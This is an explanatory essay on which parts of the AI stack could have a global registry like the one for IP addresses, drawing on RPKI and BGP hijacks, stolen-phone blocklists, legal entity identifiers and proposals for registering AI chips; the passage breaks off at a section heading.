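# Which parts of the AI stack could have a global registry like the one for IP addresses?

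## How do IP addresses and domain names stay unique, and who enforces it?

An IP address is a number that identifies a connection to the internet, so that other machines can send data to it. The older kind, IPv4, is 32 binary digits long, which allows about 4.3 billion addresses. People write them as four numbers, such as 162.55.80.8. The newer kind, IPv6, is 128 binary digits long. A domain name, such as example.com, is a memorable name that software translates into an address before connecting. Public addresses and names are useful only while each has one holder. If two unrelated networks used the same address, routers could not tell which network a packet of data was for, and each network would lose part of its traffic to the other.

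A registry keeps identifiers unique. It is an authoritative list that ties each identifier to one thing and to whoever is responsible for it. Running a registry can involve two jobs. Registration means recording a thing that already exists, without deciding who may have it. Allocation means deciding who gets how much of a limited resource, and recording the decision. The bodies that manage internet addresses do both worldwide, and they have no police to enforce their decisions. The system is largely self-enforcing because those who ignore it lose by doing so, without a regulator having to act. Whether chips, models or any other part of AI could have a registry of this kind depends on why the internet registries work and how well they work, since their enforcement has large gaps.

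### From IANA down to a customer

*The Internet Numbers Registry System* (Housley, Curran and colleagues, 2013), also known as RFC 7020, describes a hierarchy with the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) at the top. IANA is a role performed by ICANN, a Californian non-profit that has worked without a US government contract since 2016. IANA gives large blocks of addresses to five regional internet registries: ARIN for North America, LACNIC for Latin America, RIPE NCC for Europe, the Middle East and parts of Asia, APNIC for much of Asia and the Pacific, and AFRINIC for Africa. AFRINIC's governance broke down for several years. The regional registries pass smaller blocks to local internet registries, such as internet providers and hosting companies, which supply their customers.

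Softaculous, a company that sells software to hosting firms, ran its update server in the block of 256 addresses from 162.55.80.0 to 162.55.80.255. Engineers write this block as 162.55.80.0/24, where 24 is the number of leading binary digits that all its addresses share, so a smaller number means a larger block. Softaculous got the addresses from Hetzner, a German hosting company that holds the surrounding block of 65,536 addresses, 162.55.0.0/16. Hetzner's block is registered in the database of RIPE NCC, which is below IANA in the hierarchy. The block is unusual only in that it dates from a 1992 allocation, before most of the regional registries existed, according to Ipregistry's *A 33-Hour BGP Hijack Passed RPKI, Fooled Let's Encrypt, and Shipped Malware* (2026), an account of an attack on Softaculous's addresses.

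RFC 7020 gives the system three goals. The first is to manage a finite pool of addresses, which can run out because they have a fixed length. Registries are meant to allocate them according to networks' operational needs and the remaining supply. The second goal is to allocate addresses hierarchically, so that when neighbouring addresses go to one provider, a single routing announcement can cover them all and routers have fewer entries to store. Even so, APNIC's *IPv4 Routing Table Report* (2026) counted 1,033,567 IPv4 routes on 14 February 2026. The third goal is to keep accurate registration records, so that no address goes to two parties at once and each holder's details are correct.

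These goals can conflict. Giving a growing provider one large block of addresses keeps routing tables short but uses up the pool faster. Housley and colleagues leave such trade-offs to policies that the registries' communities develop. They also say the registry system doesn't cover whether or how anyone announces a block to the rest of the internet, which is done on routers that other people run.

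### The single root of the domain name system

Domain names are more centralised than IP addresses. *ICANN and the IETF* (Huberman, 2026) describes a name lookup as a chain of referrals. The root zone, the list at the top of the system, points to the servers for .com, which point to the servers for example.com, and so on. Every lookup starts from the root unless the software still has a stored answer from an earlier one. With IP addresses, the hierarchy is needed only to hand out a block, and routers then forward traffic without consulting IANA.

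So names are unique only as long as everyone starts from the same root. Any group can technically set up a second root, and several have. But nearly everyone's software uses the common root and can't reach names that exist only in a rival one, so a business gains little by registering a name there. The same incentive supports IANA's less famous registries. Software developers use them to look up port numbers, error codes and identifiers for encryption methods, as Huberman notes, because a program that used private values would fail to communicate with other people's programs.

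### Who turns away a false announcement

IP addresses have no central lookup like the one for domain names, so the networks themselves have to do the enforcing. The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks, called autonomous systems, each with a registered number. Each network uses the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to tell its neighbours which address blocks it can deliver traffic to, and the neighbours pass the announcement on. If two announcements overlap, routers follow the one for the smaller block. BGP itself cannot check whether a network holds the addresses it announces.

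On 24 February 2008 Pakistan Telecom tried to block YouTube inside Pakistan by announcing a small block of YouTube's addresses as its own. Its provider, PCCW Global, accepted the announcement and passed it on. For roughly two hours, YouTube's traffic from around the world went to Pakistan, as IPinfo's *RPKI Now Protects 70% of Internet Routes* (2026) recounts. A provider that had compared the announcement with the registry's entry would have refused it, but no general law required anyone to check. Operators do have commercial reasons to follow the registry. A network that accepts false routes sends its own customers' traffic to the wrong place, and a network that announces other people's addresses gives neighbouring networks grounds to stop accepting its announcements.

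Governments have recently added some pressure. *ru-RPKI-ready* (Gouda, Fontugne and Testart, 2025) mentions a 2024 step by the US Federal Communications Commission towards requiring internet providers to plan for better route security, though it calls the step a proposal in one place and a ruling in another. It also reports that some cloud companies now enforce route security privately by refusing customers who have not signed their routes.

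### Signed route authorisations

Checking an announcement by hand against a database is slow, and the database may be outdated. The Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI), for which the regional registries began issuing certificates in 2011, lets routers check announcements automatically. It relies on three tools that are also used in nearly every proposal for registering parts of AI. A hash is a short number computed from a file, and changing any bit of the file changes the hash. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. Signing software normally computes the signature from the file's hash, so any later edit to the file makes the check fail. A certificate is a signed statement that a key belongs to a particular person, organisation or device.

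In RPKI, the regional registry issues a certificate that ties an address block to its holder's key. The holder uses that key to sign a route origin authorisation, a record of which autonomous system may announce the block and the smallest piece of it that system may announce separately. Other networks download these records, verify the signatures up the chain to the five regional registries, and compare incoming announcements with the verified records. Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes* (2026) describes three possible outcomes. An announcement that matches a record is valid. One that has the wrong origin, or covers a smaller piece than the record allows, is invalid, and a checking network drops it. One that no authorisation covers is unknown, and routers accept it as they would without RPKI.

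Checking the authorisations takes little computing power. At the end of 2025 the system held 344,209 of them, covering 1.82 billion IPv4 addresses, and a four-core computer verified the whole worldwide collection in 35 seconds in a test that APNIC (2026) published. Changes to RPKI records also disturb the network very little. They accounted for less than 1% of all routing updates in a study of more than eleven years of data, summarised in Domain Brief's *RPKI verursacht weniger als ein Prozent der BGP-Updates* (2026).

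Coverage is still far from complete. *Routing security in APAC* (Hermoso, 2026) reports that in February 2026, 60.3% of IPv4 routes worldwide were valid, 37.7% had no authorisation and 2.0% were invalid. Most of the invalid routes look like clerical errors. The most common cause was a mismatch between the announcing network's number and the number in the authorisation. A year earlier, it was announcements more specific than the holder had allowed for. IPinfo's count, which includes IPv6, put the valid share at 70.3% in late September, up from 54.0% a year before.

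Those figures measure signing, and far fewer networks check the routes they receive. Hermoso puts the share of measurement points behind networks that reject invalid routes at 26.6%. *Beyond origin validation* (Servillo, Spadaccino and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of more than 28,000 networks in which 36.2% did no checking at all and only 12.3% had full protection. Operators have less incentive to check than to sign. Signing carries little risk and protects an operator's own addresses, while checking may cut off legitimate traffic because of someone else's typing error and mostly benefits other networks.

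Although few networks check routes, invalid ones don't spread widely. IPinfo counted how many of the routers that feed two public archives of routing data each route reached. A typical valid route reached 596 of them, a typical unsigned route 595, and a typical invalid route two. Part of that gap could arise because invalid routes are unusual and local, and would not have spread far anyway. But one of IPinfo's cases comes close to a controlled comparison. The Italian carrier WIND TRE announces 34 routes inside its own address space that its own authorisations forbid. None of them reaches more than 77 of the routers, while the correctly signed blocks around them reach about 617.

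Most of the largest carriers drop invalid routes, as Gouda and colleagues note, and a route they drop has few other ways to spread worldwide. A minority of networks can therefore do much of the enforcement for a registry, provided that everyone else's traffic has to pass through them.

### How China went from 4% to 81%

China accounted for much of the past year's growth, and its case shows how quickly signing can spread when few parties have to act. Kentik's *China Rolls out the ROAs* reports that coverage of Chinese routes rose from 4% to 81% between April and July 2026. IPinfo's figures, which count IPv4 addresses, are similar, rising from 3.7% in September 2025 to 83.0% a year later.

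The immediate cause was that CNNIC, the national registry between APNIC and Chinese networks, published authorisations in bulk for the big carriers. Between 1 April and 20 July, its entries rose from 2,336 to 95,535, counting each distinct pairing of an address block with a permitted network as one entry. A single signed file for China Mobile's backbone grew from 69 entries to 19,975.

The motive is less clear, and Kentik does not offer one. CNNIC had held a forum on the subject in October 2025, written a deployment guide and run courses, according to Yu (2026) in *CNNIC UPDATE*, so the drive was certainly not a sudden reaction. In March 2026 Hermoso already expected Chinese figures to improve because CNNIC had committed itself. Four government bodies issued joint opinions on IP addresses, domain names and related resources on 13 July, which USITO's *MIIT, CAC, NDRC, and NDA Jointly Release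 Guiding Opinions* summarises. The rise was nearly over by then, so the document cannot have started it, though the policy behind it may have. The attacks on Chinese carriers that began in June cannot have started it either.

### Attacks that pass the check

Those attacks show the limits of origin checks. BGPKIT's *A 2026 BGP Hijack Campaign Against Chinese ISPs* (2026) reconstructs them from public archives. From 10 June to 7 July, two networks announced 13 small address blocks belonging to China Mobile, China Unicom and China Telecom as their own. None of the blocks had an authorisation, so networks that check origins had nothing to compare the announcements with. From 19 July, the attackers instead kept the true carrier's number as the origin and inserted one of their own networks next to it as a supposed provider. Origin checks let these routes through because they read only the last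 number in the path, which was correct. On 1 August the forged paths covered 1,294 China Mobile blocks, and they disappeared only after 14 October. That month *Forged internet 'road signs' send users to gambling sites* (2026), by China's state broadcaster CGTN, reported that attackers abroad had diverted users in several provinces by hijacking routing and address data. It did not establish that this was the same operation.

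The same trick worked against the Softaculous addresses. At 20:57 UTC on 28 August 2026, a Romanian hosting network began announcing 162.55.80.0/24 with Hetzner's network number as the origin. Hetzner had signed an authorisation that allowed its network to announce any part of the /16 down to a /24, so the forged route counted as valid. Networks that received it preferred it to Hetzner's own route because it was more specific. Madory (2026), in *Latest BGP Hijack Targets Hosting Software Vendor*, argues that an authorisation matching the real route exactly would have greatly reduced the forged route's spread. According to Virtualizor's *Security Incident* (2026), the victim's own account, the incident lasted about 33 hours in two waves, and at the peaks about 72% of the measured networks were sending traffic for these addresses to the attacker.

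A remedy exists, but few networks use it. In a newer kind of RPKI record, called ASPA, a network signs a list of its providers, and routers that check the record can reject a path that runs through a provider not on the list. *Seventy AS 0 ASPA objects, and the networks behind them* (Zhang, 2026) reports that 4,136 networks had published one by 16 November 2026. That is up from 556 at the end of 2025 but still only about one in twenty networks. Nine of the 15 providers that appear most often in other networks' lists have not published their own.

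Some attacks need no forged route. APNIC's *RPKI vs social engineering* (2026) describes a hijacker who showed a multinational carrier forged identity papers, posed as the holder of a registered network number and got a connection. The signatures were all valid, but the carrier had failed to verify its customer's identity. Servillo and colleagues point out that some classes of attack, such as flooding routers with updates or crashing their connections with malformed messages, have no cryptographic defence.

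### Website certificates

The Softaculous attacker also needed to get past a second registry-like system. When a browser opens a secure site, the site presents a certificate, and the browser checks that it was signed by an issuer on its trust list, the list of issuers it accepts. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla each maintain one. Any company can sign certificates, but they are useless to a website if the main trust lists leave the issuer out. In 2011, an intruder used the systems of the Dutch issuer DigiNotar to create false certificates. The browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists, and it was bankrupt within weeks.

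Before signing a certificate, an issuer must check that the applicant controls the domain name. Let's Encrypt, which issues certificates free and automatically, does this by contacting the site. Because a local hijack could divert that test, it runs the test from five places and requires most of the results to agree. In August the hijack spread so widely that the test reached the attacker's server anyway. Let's Encrypt issued a genuine certificate for 26 of the company's domain names, and users saw no warning. Madory concludes that a certificate's guarantee of identity is only as reliable as the routing beneath it.

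One more safeguard was the transparency log, a public record of signed entries that can be added to but not silently altered. Its software chains the entries together with hashes, so removing or changing an old one would change every later hash of the log. Chrome and Safari reject certificates that come without proof of logging, so issuers have little choice but to log them. The log makes fraud visible, but it can help stop fraud only if someone is watching. The false certificate appeared in the public logs 33 minutes after the hijack began, by Ipregistry's timing, and anyone watching for Softaculous's names could have seen it there. The first wave ended about eleven hours later.

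A simpler safeguard, checking a signature on the package itself, would have stopped the damage. The company's update program installed whatever the server sent, so a handful of servers received malicious software.

### What happened when IPv4 ran out

RFC 7020 lists managing the address pool as its first goal, but the IPv4 pool eventually ran out. IANA gave its last five large blocks to the regional registries in February 2011, one to each. ARIN exhausted its stock in September 2015 and RIPE NCC in November 2019. After that, networks that needed IPv4 addresses mostly had to get them from other networks that could spare some, and the regional registries changed their rules to let holders transfer blocks.

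A market in addresses followed, and Everywan, a network vendor, gives 2026 prices of roughly $7,700 to $10,200 for a block of 256, or about $30 to $40 an address. The buyer is paying for the change in the registry's entry. Without it, the buyer could not sign a route authorisation, and a careful provider would decline to carry the buyer's route announcement. Although allocation had largely stopped, accurate registration mattered more than before because every seller needed it to prove what was for sale.

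IPv6, which engineers specified in the 1990s, was supposed to make the market in IPv4 addresses unnecessary, because its own addresses are in practice inexhaustible. Three decades later, the two systems still run side by side. A device that has only an IPv6 address cannot communicate directly with one that has only IPv4, so a network that adopts IPv6 still has to keep IPv4 running, and early adopters gained little. Many providers instead have thousands of customers share a few IPv4 addresses. Servillo and colleagues count around 219,000 entries in the global IPv6 routing table, about a fifth of the IPv4 figure. This comparison somewhat overstates IPv6's lag, because IPv6 blocks are larger and need fewer entries.

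### The parts of the AI stack

The layers of the AI stack differ from IP addresses and from one another. At the bottom are chips, specialised processors that a few companies design and even fewer manufacture. Data centres link thousands of them to supply computing power, which developers use to train a model on data (text, images, code and recordings), much of it copied from the web. Training produces weights, the numbers that make up the model together with the program that runs them. Weights are an ordinary but very large computer file. Unlike two holders of one IP address, two companies that hold the same file can both use it without interfering with each other.

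Developers and outside testers then run evaluations, sets of tasks that measure what a model can do and whether it behaves safely, and publish some of the results. Once in use, the model produces outputs such as text, pictures, sound and video, which people pass on with no sign of where they came from. More and more models also work as agents, programs that carry out tasks for someone by visiting websites, spending money and dealing with other agents. The other side often has no reliable way to find out who is responsible for an agent.

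## What must be true of a thing before a global registry of it can work?

The word "registry" covers three jobs. The first is naming things so that others can find them, as when software looks up example.com. The second is recording who is responsible for each thing, so that an engineer whose network is under attack knows whom to call. The third is rationing, or allocation.

The internet registries do all three jobs for IP addresses with a single entry. Housley and colleagues treat uniqueness, which makes naming possible, as part of the record-keeping. The registries require networks to say who they are and accept whatever amount policy allows, and networks comply because they want numbers that nobody else uses.

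Most proposals for registering parts of AI would record who is responsible for those parts or ration them, but would not name them. A government may want to know who owns each advanced chip, but the owner can use the chip without reporting it and gains nothing by doing so.

Even on the internet, the incentive covers only the parts of an entry that machines use. A website loads just as well if its owner gave a false postal address, and many owners have. The hijacker who got a connection with forged identity papers exploited the same gap. A registry can therefore be very reliable about which number belongs to which account but much less reliable about who is behind the account.

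### Five conditions

Registries of IP addresses work for reasons that other things may or may not share. Five of these reasons can serve as a test.

Lasting identity means that each thing has one identifier, which stays attached to it. IP addresses meet this condition easily because the number is itself the thing being registered, so it can't be removed. Chips, phones and computer files exist apart from their labels, so someone has to attach the label, and whoever checks it later needs a way to tell whether anyone has altered the label or moved it to something else.

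It also helps if only a few organizations issue the thing being registered. All public IP addresses come from IANA, so the list can be complete from the start. The same concentration let one Chinese registry sign for most of the country's routes within four months. If anyone could make new addresses at home, the registries would first have to discover them.

Dependence means that the thing works worse when it is unregistered. Addresses on home networks lack this dependence. Routers in millions of homes hand out the same addresses, such as 192.168.1.2, from ranges that engineers set aside for private use. No one registers these addresses, and this causes no harm because nobody outside the house needs to reach them directly.

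People who deal with the thing must also be able to check it with little effort when they deal with it. Many network operators skip the check of route announcements even though it is automatic, and most would skip it if it required a laboratory or a site visit.

Finally, operators should have little to gain by staying out of the registry. Ordinary network operators want others to find their networks, and hiding from the registry would prevent that. Hijackers do gain by staying out, but they are a very small minority of operators, and the others have reasons to act against them.

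Rationing needs a sixth condition, scarcity. Domain names and IPv6 addresses are practically unlimited, and their registries work without rationing them tightly. IPv4 addresses are scarce, and nobody can create more, because the number of 32-digit binary numbers is fixed. Rationing them also required dependence. Networks accepted the ration because an address from outside the registry was of little use to them.

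### The incentive as a small game

An example with invented numbers shows the difference that dependence makes. Suppose that reaching the whole internet is worth 100 a year to a network, and that registering its addresses costs 2 in fees and effort. If other networks refuse traffic routes to unregistered addresses, a network that hasn't registered loses reach in proportion to how many refuse. A company's chip might also do computing worth 100 a year and cost 2 to register, but the company runs it in its own building and needs nobody else's acceptance.

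| Share of other parties that refuse unregistered items | Network, registered | Network, unregistered | Chip, registered | Chip, unregistered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98 | 100 | 98 | 100 |
| 10% | 98 | 90 | 98 | 100 |
| 90% | 98 | 10 | 98 | 100 |

Registering is worthwhile when *s* × *V* is greater than *c*, where *V* is the part of the thing's value that depends on other parties, *s* is the share of those parties that refuse unregistered items, and *c* is the cost of registering. The network therefore does better by registering as soon as more than 2% of the others refuse. For the chip, *V* is zero, so its owner does better by not registering, however many refuse.

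Real networks have a stronger incentive to register than the table suggests. A network that picks its own number will probably choose one already in use and lose traffic, even if nobody checks. Refusals also do more damage than their share implies, because the largest carriers are among those that refuse. The incentive to sign a route authorisation is weaker, since unsigned routes still spread almost everywhere.

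It also matters whether the other party to a transaction has a reason to check the registry. Network operators reject false routes to protect their own customers, but someone renting computing time has little reason to avoid an unregistered chip, since it gives the same results as a registered one, perhaps at a lower price.

A law can supply the missing incentive with a fine. If inspectors catch one unregistered chip in twenty, the fine has to exceed 40 before it outweighs a registration cost of 2. A fine that size is feasible for owners with nothing to hide. But the people a registry can refuse have the most reason to avoid it. If the registry exists to keep chips from certain buyers, those buyers would lose their chips by registering them. Registering a chip would then cost them 100, so the fine would have to exceed 2,000, or twenty times what the chip earns in a year.

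### Stolen phones go where nobody blocks them

Mobile phones already have a worldwide registry of physical devices. Each phone has a 15-digit serial number, the IMEI, which identifies it to mobile networks. The GSMA, the mobile operators' trade body, keeps a global list of stolen phones' IMEIs, and an operator that downloads the list can refuse to connect those phones.

Phone manufacturers put the numbers in, so few organizations issue them, and operators can check a number automatically. The numbers are less reliable as lasting identifiers, partly because some phones have several modems, each with its own number. A resolution from the United Nations' telecommunications agency (ITU, 2024) also mentions devices whose identifiers someone has tampered with to get them back on the market.

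The larger weakness is that few operators take part. In *Fighting Back*, a Mobile News interview, the GSMA's Jason Smith says that only about 130 of roughly 800 operators contribute data. Some of these download the list selectively, so phones stolen in certain countries still work on their networks. Pakistan runs its own register, which is not connected to the global one.

Thieves responded by exporting phones. People reported about 80,000 smartphones stolen in London in 2024. Darren Scates, the Metropolitan Police's technology chief, told MPs that about 75% of stolen phones went abroad, with about 28% going to Algeria and another 28% to China and Hong Kong combined, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025). He said blocking worked fairly well within the UK, but a phone that cost £1,000 to £1,300 new still sold for £300 to £400 on the street.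 In a sample of 4,177 stolen iPhones, 84% later connected to Apple's network, four-fifths of them from overseas, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met Police urges phone manufacturers to fix security issues fuelling thefts*, though a connection alone doesn't prove that the phone was usable.

An IP address is useful only if nearly every network accepts it, while a phone needs only one network. If 799 operators blocked a stolen phone and one did not, thieves could still sell it to that operator's customers, though the cost of getting it there would shrink the market. That operator has little reason to block the phone, because it gains a paying customer and the victim lives in another country. In the game's terms, a high share of refusals does little damage when the owner can choose whom to deal with.

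Phones do depend on one other party, the company that supplies their software. The police had been asking Apple and Google since October 2023 to cut stolen phones off from their online services, but neither had agreed by June 2025. The companies worried, among other things, that people would misuse the system to block someone else's phone. Dion Price, whose company Trustonic locks phones for operators and shops in 35 countries, told the same MPs that the technology was already good enough. His clients use it because they lose money when a phone disappears from a lorry or a customer stops paying instalments.

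The Metropolitan Police's *Met and Apple join forces to disrupt global criminal networks* describes how Apple changed its security system worldwide in 2026 and began exchanging data on stolen phones with the police. 9to5Mac reports that Apple had blocked illicit software that thieves used to reset iPhones for resale. London recorded 39,793 phone thefts and robberies from January to August, down from 49,136 in the same months of 2025, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met seizes hundreds of stolen phones as thefts hit four-year low* (2026). It is hard to say how much of the fall is due to Apple, because thefts were already falling in 2025 and the police were arresting hundreds of people. But more thieves now contact victims, posing as a trusted organisation, to trick them out of their passwords, which suggests that the locks matter.

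The GSMA was pursuing a similar shortcut in 2025. It planned to list the identifiers of the SIM chips built into newer phones, so that the firms that send subscriptions to those chips could refuse the ones in stolen phones, even where the local operator had no blocking equipment.

### Company identifiers spread when regulators required them

The legal entity identifier is a 20-character code for a company, fund or other organisation that takes part in financial transactions. The G20 governments endorsed it in 2012, after a financial crisis in which regulators had struggled to work out which firms owed what to whom. The codes are not scarce, and a company can operate without one unless someone it deals with requires one.

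In January 2018, new European Union trading rules gave many companies a reason to get a Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), because investment firms had to obtain the code from clients before providing services that the firms would need to report. WatersTechnology's *LEI Uptake Still Brisk Post-Mifid II Deadline* puts new codes at 19,000 in the first quarter of 2017. The number reached almost 400,000 in the last quarter, just before the rules took effect, and fell to 167,353 in the quarter after, according to the *Global LEI System Business Report* (2018) from GLEIF, the foundation that manages the system. The EU's markets regulator still had to grant a six-month grace period.

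The rule worked because it made companies need a code at a point where checks already took place. Regulators supervised the investment firms, which turned away clients without a code because they could otherwise lose their licences. This is a weaker form of self-enforcement than the internet's because it still needs a regulator, but the regulator has far fewer parties to watch than if it had to track down every company that might trade.

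Few companies registered where there were no such checkpoints. The *Thematic Review on Implementation of the Legal Entity Identifier* (2019), from the FSB, which coordinates financial regulators for the G20, found that adoption had been most successful where regulators required the code. Outside securities and derivatives markets, it found coverage too low for voluntary take-up to drive further growth. A-Team Insight's report on the review puts coverage at 2% to 7% of eligible entities in the US, Canada and the EU, and much lower elsewhere.

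The same pattern still holds. *The LEI in Numbers* (Kech, 2026) counts more than 3.1 million active codes, with 92,000 new ones in the second quarter of 2026. India grew fastest, at 7.1% in the quarter, after its central bank made the code compulsory in March for participants in the markets it regulates. Companies are meant to confirm their details every year, yet the renewal rate was only 57.1%, probably because many companies need the code to open an account or complete a deal and have little use for it afterwards. By contrast, a network needs its address every day, so its operator quickly notices if the entry is wrong.

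### Does it matter that AI has no root?

Some people who know the internet's institutions well doubt that those institutions have much to offer AI. In CircleID's *Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance*, Chris McElroy, who took part in ICANN's early working groups, remarks that ICANN manages a root that must be unique, whereas AI has no root. He leaves open whether this makes AI harder or easier to govern. In a comment below the article, Mark Datysgeld argues that whoever controls the one root that everyone uses has real power, but nobody needs a common root to use a language model. People can copy the weights, retrain them and run the result themselves, whatever a central body decides.

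Charles Mok, a former chair of one of ICANN's regional user groups, writes in CircleID's *Do We Need Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance?* that people once aspired to "one world, one Internet", but no sane person wants one world with one AI. He also points out that registries can charge for domain names because each name must lead to one place, and that the fees pay for the institutions. A registry of models would need other funding, from governments or from developers with no reason of their own to pay.

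Datysgeld is right about weights, because copies of a model do not conflict with each other the way duplicate IP addresses do. Mok's slogan proves less than it seems to, because one registry can cover many products, just as hundreds of millions of competing websites share one DNS root.

People can also be made to depend on a list without a root. The large carriers keep most false routes from spreading without one. iPhones similarly depend on Apple's servers, and clients who want to trade depend on European investment firms. Datysgeld says the real question is where AI's chokepoints are, and he suggests computing supply, distribution platforms and legal compliance. He doubts that these will constrain AI tightly, because capable open models already run on a consumer graphics card with 12 to 16 gigabytes of memory and copies exist on disks all over the world.

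That is a serious problem for a registry of models, but less so for other parts of the stack. Nobody can download a copy of a processor, and very few factories make the most advanced ones. An agent that offers a service to strangers also needs a name they can find it by, and a domain name under the existing root would be enough.

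## Can AI chips be registered by serial number?

AI chips leave the factory with serial numbers, so a register could start from the makers' records. The relevant chips are the large processors in data centres, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs) such as Nvidia's H100, which cost tens of thousands of dollars each. Since October 2022 the US government has restricted exports of the most powerful ones to China. Smugglers have evaded these restrictions for years, and a register would have to withstand their methods.

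### Stickers, fuses and keys

The simplest identifier is a serial number on a label. Staff can read it without switching anything on, but anyone with a printer can copy it. US prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers from an American manufacturer in 2024 and 2025, and that many of them went on to China. The people involved allegedly set out thousands of non-working dummy servers to satisfy inspectors. Before a visit by the US Commerce Department, surveillance cameras filmed two men using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto the dummies, according to *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York. No court has yet ruled on the charges. Policy analyst Gregory Allen's written testimony to a House committee quotes an earlier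 press investigation, from December 2024, which found smugglers copying the serial numbers of servers already in China onto other machines.

Chipmakers also put an identifier in the silicon, typically by burning microscopic fuses during production. Unlike a label, this number can't be peeled off, and software can read it. But it isn't secret, so someone who has read it can program another device to report the same number.

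A secret key is much harder to copy than a serial number. The maker stores the key in the chip, in circuits designed never to reveal it, and signs a certificate for the matching public key. To check the chip, an inspector's computer sends it a new random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key, and the computer checks the signature against the certificate. A recording of an earlier answer would fail because each check uses a different number. Nvidia's data-centre chips have had such keys since the H100, released in 2022.

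The key has to be on the same piece of silicon as the processor. A separate security chip costs less than a dollar, but a smuggler could unsolder it and fit it to a dummy. Someone with a good laboratory might also extract keys from the silicon, one chip at a time. It would be easier to have a dummy server in Malaysia pass the random number over the internet to the real chip in China and return a genuine signature. This works because the signature proves which chip produced it but not where that chip was. An inspector in the room can prevent this by unplugging the network cable. A remote inspector can time the reply instead, and *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, suggests combining such timing checks with a central chip registry.

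### Four designers and a handful of factories

Four American companies, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, design nearly all the AI chips now in data centres, according to *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, 2026). According to a 2023 article in the magazine Asterisk, fewer than two dozen factories could make advanced AI chips, and Taiwan's TSMC made the leading ones.

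The research group Convergence Analysis concluded in 2024 that the US could register chips at manufacture by dealing with only two or three companies, since Nvidia and AMD had more than 95% of the market. Tracking the chips afterwards would be much harder, because US law has precedents for making American companies report transfers of military technology but none for making foreign companies report sales to each other. The US government would have to broaden the rule that applies its export controls to goods made abroad with American technology, and cut off companies that didn't report from American suppliers. Convergence Analysis expected allies to object to that much American surveillance.

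### From the factory to the scrapheap

The Asterisk article proposed a register that would list each chip's serial number and owner and be updated whenever a chip changed hands, was damaged or was retired. A government agency seemed most likely to run it, but an international agency, a trade association or an independent watchdog could also do so.

The article borrowed from a 2023 framework by Yonadav Shavit, then a doctoral researcher at Harvard, which combined measures for chips, data centres and the supply chain. Shavit suggested that chips occasionally store snapshots of their computations during training. Inspectors could then compare the snapshots with what the developer had declared, without seeing the developer's most sensitive secrets. This check only works on chips the inspectors know about, so someone also has to track who owns the rest.

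A later plan described how an international non-profit named OHGOOD, the Organisation Housing the GPU & Others' Owners Database, would record chips and their sales. The maker would submit each new chip's identifier and technical details. The buyer would have to confirm each sale, because a seller could otherwise name a buyer who never received anything. Having every chip sign a message at every sale would be stronger evidence, but resellers handle boxed goods and can't install thousands of chips to prove they have them. Instead, both sides would confirm the details within about seven days, using accounts that require proof of who ultimately owns the company.

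Gamers and film studios buy some of the same processors as AI developers. For small purchases like these, the shop would record an order number and the registry would stop tracking the chips. A large developer that later bought those chips would have to put them back on the register.

A typical AI server holds eight GPUs, and technicians replace the ones that fail, so a register of server serial numbers would soon be out of date about the chips inside. The register has to follow each chip, including those that go back to the maker. Retirement is a weak point because an owner could report a chip destroyed when it is really in another country. OHGOOD would investigate when an owner reported a large batch destroyed, lost or stolen. It could also drop old chip models from the register once they no longer mattered for advanced AI.

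The US has not built a register like this. Convergence Analysis had expected the executive branch to want one soon, to make its export controls work better. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that enforces those controls, still relies on trade and licensing data, intelligence, tips, companies' own disclosures and checks abroad, as Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's CSET explains in an interview with Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*

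A US rule of 19 November 2026 is the closest thing to transfer reporting. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, or to transfer them within those countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Transactions with qualifying American-owned buyers are exempt, but the exporter must report them. Lawful sales will therefore produce licence applications and reports, but not one combined list of chips and their owners. Congress is also negotiating the Chip Security Act, which would require some way of detecting whether exported chips have moved.

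### Checking the list against the racks

Somebody has to compare the register with the actual machines, but they can check a random sample instead of every chip. Suppose a company has 100,000 registered chips and 1% are missing. If an inspector checks 300 chips picked at random from the register, the chance that all of them are in place is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the inspector has about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. That chance is almost the same for a fleet of a million chips, although 1% would then be 10,000 chips.

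| Share of chips missing | Chance that 300 checks find at least one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | almost 100% | 29 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 26% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 3% | 29,956 |

The calculation assumes that the inspector chooses the chips and that the owner has no time to prepare. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the bill mentions only "periodic" audits. Rehman argues that inspections need to be random or at very short notice so that owners can't move things around beforehand.

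It also assumes that the inspector can recognise a dummy. If nine in ten dummies pass inspection, the chance of catching a company that has replaced 1% of its chips with dummies falls from 95% to 26%, the same as if only 0.1% of its chips were missing. An inspector who only reads labels might pass every dummy. Checking a signature from each sampled chip takes more work, since someone has to power up the machines, but it makes the 95% figure credible.

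Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) quotes press reports that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025, while Nvidia counted about 86,000 at the company's sites. With 37% unaccounted for, checking ten of the imported chips at random would have a 99% chance of finding at least one missing. Explaining the gap is harder, because the other 50,000 could be in China, in storage or with another buyer. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of them were diverted. A register would at least identify which 50,000 chips Megaspeed had to account for.

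On-site inspections also require a lot of labour. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar (2026) recommends saving them for high-risk exports, because the Bureau of Industry and Security has a small budget and outdated technology. Private auditors could do some of the work, but the bureau has no system for accrediting them.

### How many chips reach China, and how

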